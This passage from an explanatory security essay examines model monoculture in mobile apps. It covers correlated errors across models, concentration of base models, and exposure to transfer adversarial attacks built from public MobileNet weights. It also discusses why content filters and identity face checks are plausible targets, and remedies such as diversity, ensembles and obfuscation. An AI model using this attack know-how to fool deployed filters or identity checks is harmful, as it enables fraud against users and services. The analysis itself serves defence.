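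The feature-extraction models failed on the same people more often than the fine-tuned ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the models trained from scratch had the highest joint-failure ratio, though they shared no pretrained weights. The researchers suggest that these models learned the quirks of the celebrity photos, while CLIP's much broader training data made the others less sensitive to them. If so, developers who avoid MobileNet but train on the same small public photo collection could still produce models that fail on the same inputs.

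In a second experiment, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text tasks. The tasks used different texts, so they compared failures by group instead of by individual. Feature extraction again produced the most joint failure. A method called BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged, produced about as much joint failure as full fine-tuning, which changes them all. The share of unchanged weights therefore doesn't reliably predict joint failure, and the parametric similarity scores from the app surveys can't replace a direct test.

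Language models with different origins can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. Across 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across another 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In this larger group, agreement was about 8 percentage points higher when the two models had the same architecture and about 7 points higher when they had the same developer. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

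Kim's team then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference also reflects real differences between people. Jo's team reanalysed both sets of multiple-choice questions and couldn't determine whether the models have common weaknesses or the same questions are simply hard for all of them.

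Correlated errors can also be expressed as an effective number of independent systems. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of ten forecasting agents that ran the same language model. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. The reported figures fit the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

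With n = 10, this gives about 1.4, so the ten agents were worth little more than one. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. We can't do this calculation for mobile apps because nobody has measured how correlated their errors are. From the survey data, we can only calculate how concentrated the base models are.

### How concentrated the bases are

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding the results. We can do the same for base models:

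concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

effective number of bases = 1 / concentration

Each s is the share of models that come from one base. The concentration is the chance that two models picked at random have the same base, if the same model can be picked twice. Four equally common bases give a concentration of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the effective number of bases is 1/0.25 = 4. If one base has 85% of the models and the other three have 5% each, the effective number falls to about 1.4.

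The 43 derivatives that Huang and colleagues found in apps collected by 2021 had seven bases, with 21, 9, 7, 2, 2, 1 and 1 models. Their concentration is

(21² + 9² + 7² + 2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) / 43² = 581 / 1,849 = 0.31

and the effective number of bases is about 3.2. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups of models and for the apps that Huang and Chen collected by 2022.

| Models included | Effective number, apps collected by 2021 | Effective number, apps collected by 2022 |
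|---|---|---|
| Only derivatives with a known base | 3.2 (43 models) | 3.3 (56 models) |
| All models outside Google Mobile Vision, with each unmatched model as its own base | 11.6 (85 models) | 45.0 (225 models) |
| All models, with the Mobile Vision files as one model | 2.1 (267 models) | 1.4 (1,345 models) |
| All models, with the Mobile Vision files split equally among three models | 6.1 (267 models) | 4.3 (1,345 models) |

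The first row makes reuse look concentrated partly because it leaves out every model without a known base. The second row includes those models but counts them all as unrelated. They might share bases that were not on TensorFlow Hub. If all 42 unmatched models in the earlier sample shared one unknown base, the effective number would fall from 11.6 to 3.1. For the later sample, with 169 unmatched models, it would fall from 45.0 to 1.7. These ranges are too wide for the surveys to show much about the variety of models outside Mobile Vision.

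The third row gives an upper limit on concentration, because Mobile Vision has separate detectors for faces, barcodes and text. An attack on the face detector wouldn't necessarily affect the barcode detector. The papers don't give the number of files for each detector, so the equal split in the last row is only an example.

The results also depend on what counts as one base. The 21 MobileNet derivatives include both generations of the network, which have different weights. If we split them as evenly as possible between the two generations, the effective number for the 43 derivatives rises from 3.2 to 5.1. If we instead group the 37 derivatives of MobileNet, COCO SSD MobileNet and DeepLabv3 together, because they may all have a MobileNet backbone, the effective number falls to 1.3. The narrower grouping suits an attack on particular weights, and the broader one would make sense if the weakness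 were in MobileNet's design.

Counting by training data would give a different result again. MobileNet, InceptionV3 and SqueezeNet, which account for 24 of the 43 derivatives, all commonly come with weights trained on ImageNet. The experiment with celebrity photos suggests that shared training data can matter as much as shared weights.

### A rough estimate of exposure

We can combine how common the derivatives are with how often attacks on them succeed. In apps collected by 2022, 24 of 1,345 models (1.8%) were MobileNet derivatives. In the 2021 test of ten such models, attacks that used only the public base succeeded 23% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

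1.8% × 23% = 0.4%

If an attacker prepared suitable photos for every model in the later survey, using the right version of MobileNet each time, we would expect this method to produce a wrong answer in about 0.4% of attempts. This figure is only an illustration, because we combined two samples, treated ten models as typical of 24, and ignored any attacks that also work on unrelated models.

A better attack might succeed more than 23% of the time. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made over 20,000 comparisons on image models fine-tuned from public backbones, and found that an attacker with only the backbone's weights could do almost as well as one with full access to the fine-tuned model. But even if every attack on a MobileNet derivative succeeded, only 1.8% of the models would be affected. Including all 56 derivatives, whatever their base, would raise the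 total to 4.2%. The total is low mainly because few of the models are derivatives.

Identical copies are far more common, with unmodified Mobile Vision files making up 83% of the 1,345 models. An attack that fooled these detectors 0.5% of the time would therefore produce as many wrong answers as the MobileNet attack. If each of the three detectors had a third of the copies, an attack on just one would need to succeed about 1.5% of the time to produce as many. Neither Huang study attacked these detectors, so we don't know how easy they are to fool.

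Exact copies meet the second condition for a monoculture almost automatically, unless the apps prepare photos differently or check the answers in another way.

Copies are also much more common than derivatives if we count apps instead of files. Of the apps with TensorFlow Lite models, 71% contained only Mobile Vision models, while 6% contained a MobileNet derivative. But few apps had TensorFlow Lite models, so most apps don't contain the Mobile Vision detectors.

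### What limits a mass attack

An altered photo affects only the apps that process it, unlike a computer worm, which can spread from one machine to the next without help. As Huang and colleagues note in *SoK*, users normally supply the photos themselves, so an image that can fool 20 plant identification apps may never reach any of them.

This obstacle disappears when the attacker is the app's user. Someone posting a banned image chooses which image to upload, and a fraudster chooses what the camera sees during an identity check. Content filters and face checks are therefore more plausible targets than plant identifiers. They also include some of the clearest examples of copying, such as the unsafe-image filter that Deng's team found in 19 apps and the SenseTime face check that Sun's team found in 81. An attacker who defeated one of these models could try the same trick on every app that uses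 that model.

Differences between apps can still limit an attack, much as firewalls and updates limited the Storm worm. If the attacker has to adapt the malicious image to each app's categories and image processing, the shared pretrained model only reduces the work needed to attack each app.

Counts of files also don't reflect how many people use each app, and Almeida and colleagues note that a few apps are on most phones. Suppose nine apps with a million users each contain MobileNet derivatives, and a tenth app with 100 million users has a model of its own. MobileNet derivatives are then in 90% of the apps but only 8% of the installations. If only the popular app has a derivative, the figures are 10% and 92%.

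We don't know which case is closer to reality. Popular apps are more likely to have developers who can afford to train their own models, but some of the MobileNet derivatives in the 2021 survey came from apps as large as Taobao and iQIYI. A better estimate would weight each model by how many people use it and, ideally, by how much harm its failure could cause. A photo filter that misses a face does less harm than a fooled identity check, which could let someone open a bank account in another person's name.

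### Getting a fix to users

A shared model also has a security advantage, because its publisher can fix it once for everyone. Google can do more testing and adversarial training than a developer with little computing power and a small dataset. Schneier's argument that experts can protect one widely used system better than many people can protect different ones applies to mobile models too.

The advantage depends on how the fix reaches people's phones:

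| Where the model is | What has to happen before a user gets the fix |
|---|---|
| Google Play Services or AICore | Google replaces the phone's copy. |
| A ready-made model inside an app | The supplier releases a new version, the developer rebuilds the app with it, and the user installs the update. |
| A derivative inside an app | The publisher releases a new base model, the developer retrains and tests the derivative, and the user installs the update. |

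All the models extracted in Almeida's survey were in the main app packages, so fixing any of them would have required developers to release a new version of the app and users to install it. Some users would miss the fix at each step. In a hypothetical case where half of the developers rebuilt their apps and 80% of those apps' users installed the update, the fix would reach only 40% of users. The survey also found a growing number of Caffe models years after Caffe was replaced, which suggests that developers can be slow to replace old components.

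Derivatives are the hardest to fix because the final layer depends on the backbone. The flower app's final layer was trained on the 1,280 features that one version of MobileNetV2 produces. A hardened version would probably produce different features, so the old final layer's weights would no longer suit them. The developer would need the flower photos again to train a new final layer. A developer who had also fine-tuned the backbone would have to repeat the fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning could remove much of the added protection, as it did in Ban and Dong's experiments.

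However, a faulty central update can break every app that uses the model almost simultaneously, before any of the apps' developers have tested it. Attackers can also search the new version for another weakness. Central updating therefore doesn't end a monoculture, but it can shorten the time attackers have to exploit a known weakness.

### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is for developers to choose different base models. An attacker would then have to prepare attacks on several networks, and each attack would reach fewer apps. But Schneier's point that two systems are little better than one applies here too, and the results from language models suggest that networks with different origins can still make similar mistakes. A small developer who picks an unusual base may also get a less accurate or less thoroughly tested model.

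One app can also combine several bases. Huang and Chen suggest training a model on each and taking the majority answer. Suppose an attack on one base fools the model built on it 23% of the time and each of two other models 7% of the time, the rates from the 2021 study. At least two of the three models will then be wrong 3.5% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 14% of the time with the worst possible overlap. The protection therefore depends on how often the models fail together, which nobody has measured for these models. The app must also store and run three networks, and an attacker who extracts all three can design an image to fool them together.

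Deeper fine-tuning makes a derived model less like the public model it came from. Huang and colleagues recommended in 2021 that developers change both the structure and the weights as much as possible. This should help against an attacker who prepares one image on the public model and tries it on many apps. It helps less against an attack adapted to a particular app, and it may be impractical for developers with few training photos.

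Developers can instead try to hide the model. Huang and Chen recommend encrypting the list of categories, disguising layer names, or running the model in secure hardware. These measures don't remove an inherited weakness, but they make it harder for an attacker to identify the base model and adapt an attack to the app. Some of Huang and Chen's own attacks had failed because the category list was missing.

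The *SoK* survey reports the overhead of such protection. ModelObfuscator slows a model by only about 1%, but it needs about 20% more memory and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes to the app. For comparison, the flower model from Google's guide is 8.9 megabytes. With another tool, DynaMO, an attacker could extract 53% of the weights instead of 99%, but memory use rose by 28%. A third, MMGuard, ties a model to one app so that a stolen copy gives poor answers elsewhere. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.4 seconds to the model's startup time.

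An attacker may still recover a hidden model from the phone's memory while the app is running. Secure hardware can protect more of the calculation from the attacker, but it would have to work with many different phones, frameworks and processors, and according to the survey, there are no widely used tools for this yet.

Most of the copies are ready-made detectors, and central updates are the most practical remedy for these because Google Play Services can already supply ML Kit's versions. Google could in principle add automated diversity by giving phones slightly different versions of the same detector, so an image that fooled the detector on one phone would be less likely to work on another. But the versions would need different weaknesses as well as different weights, and each would have to be tested separately.
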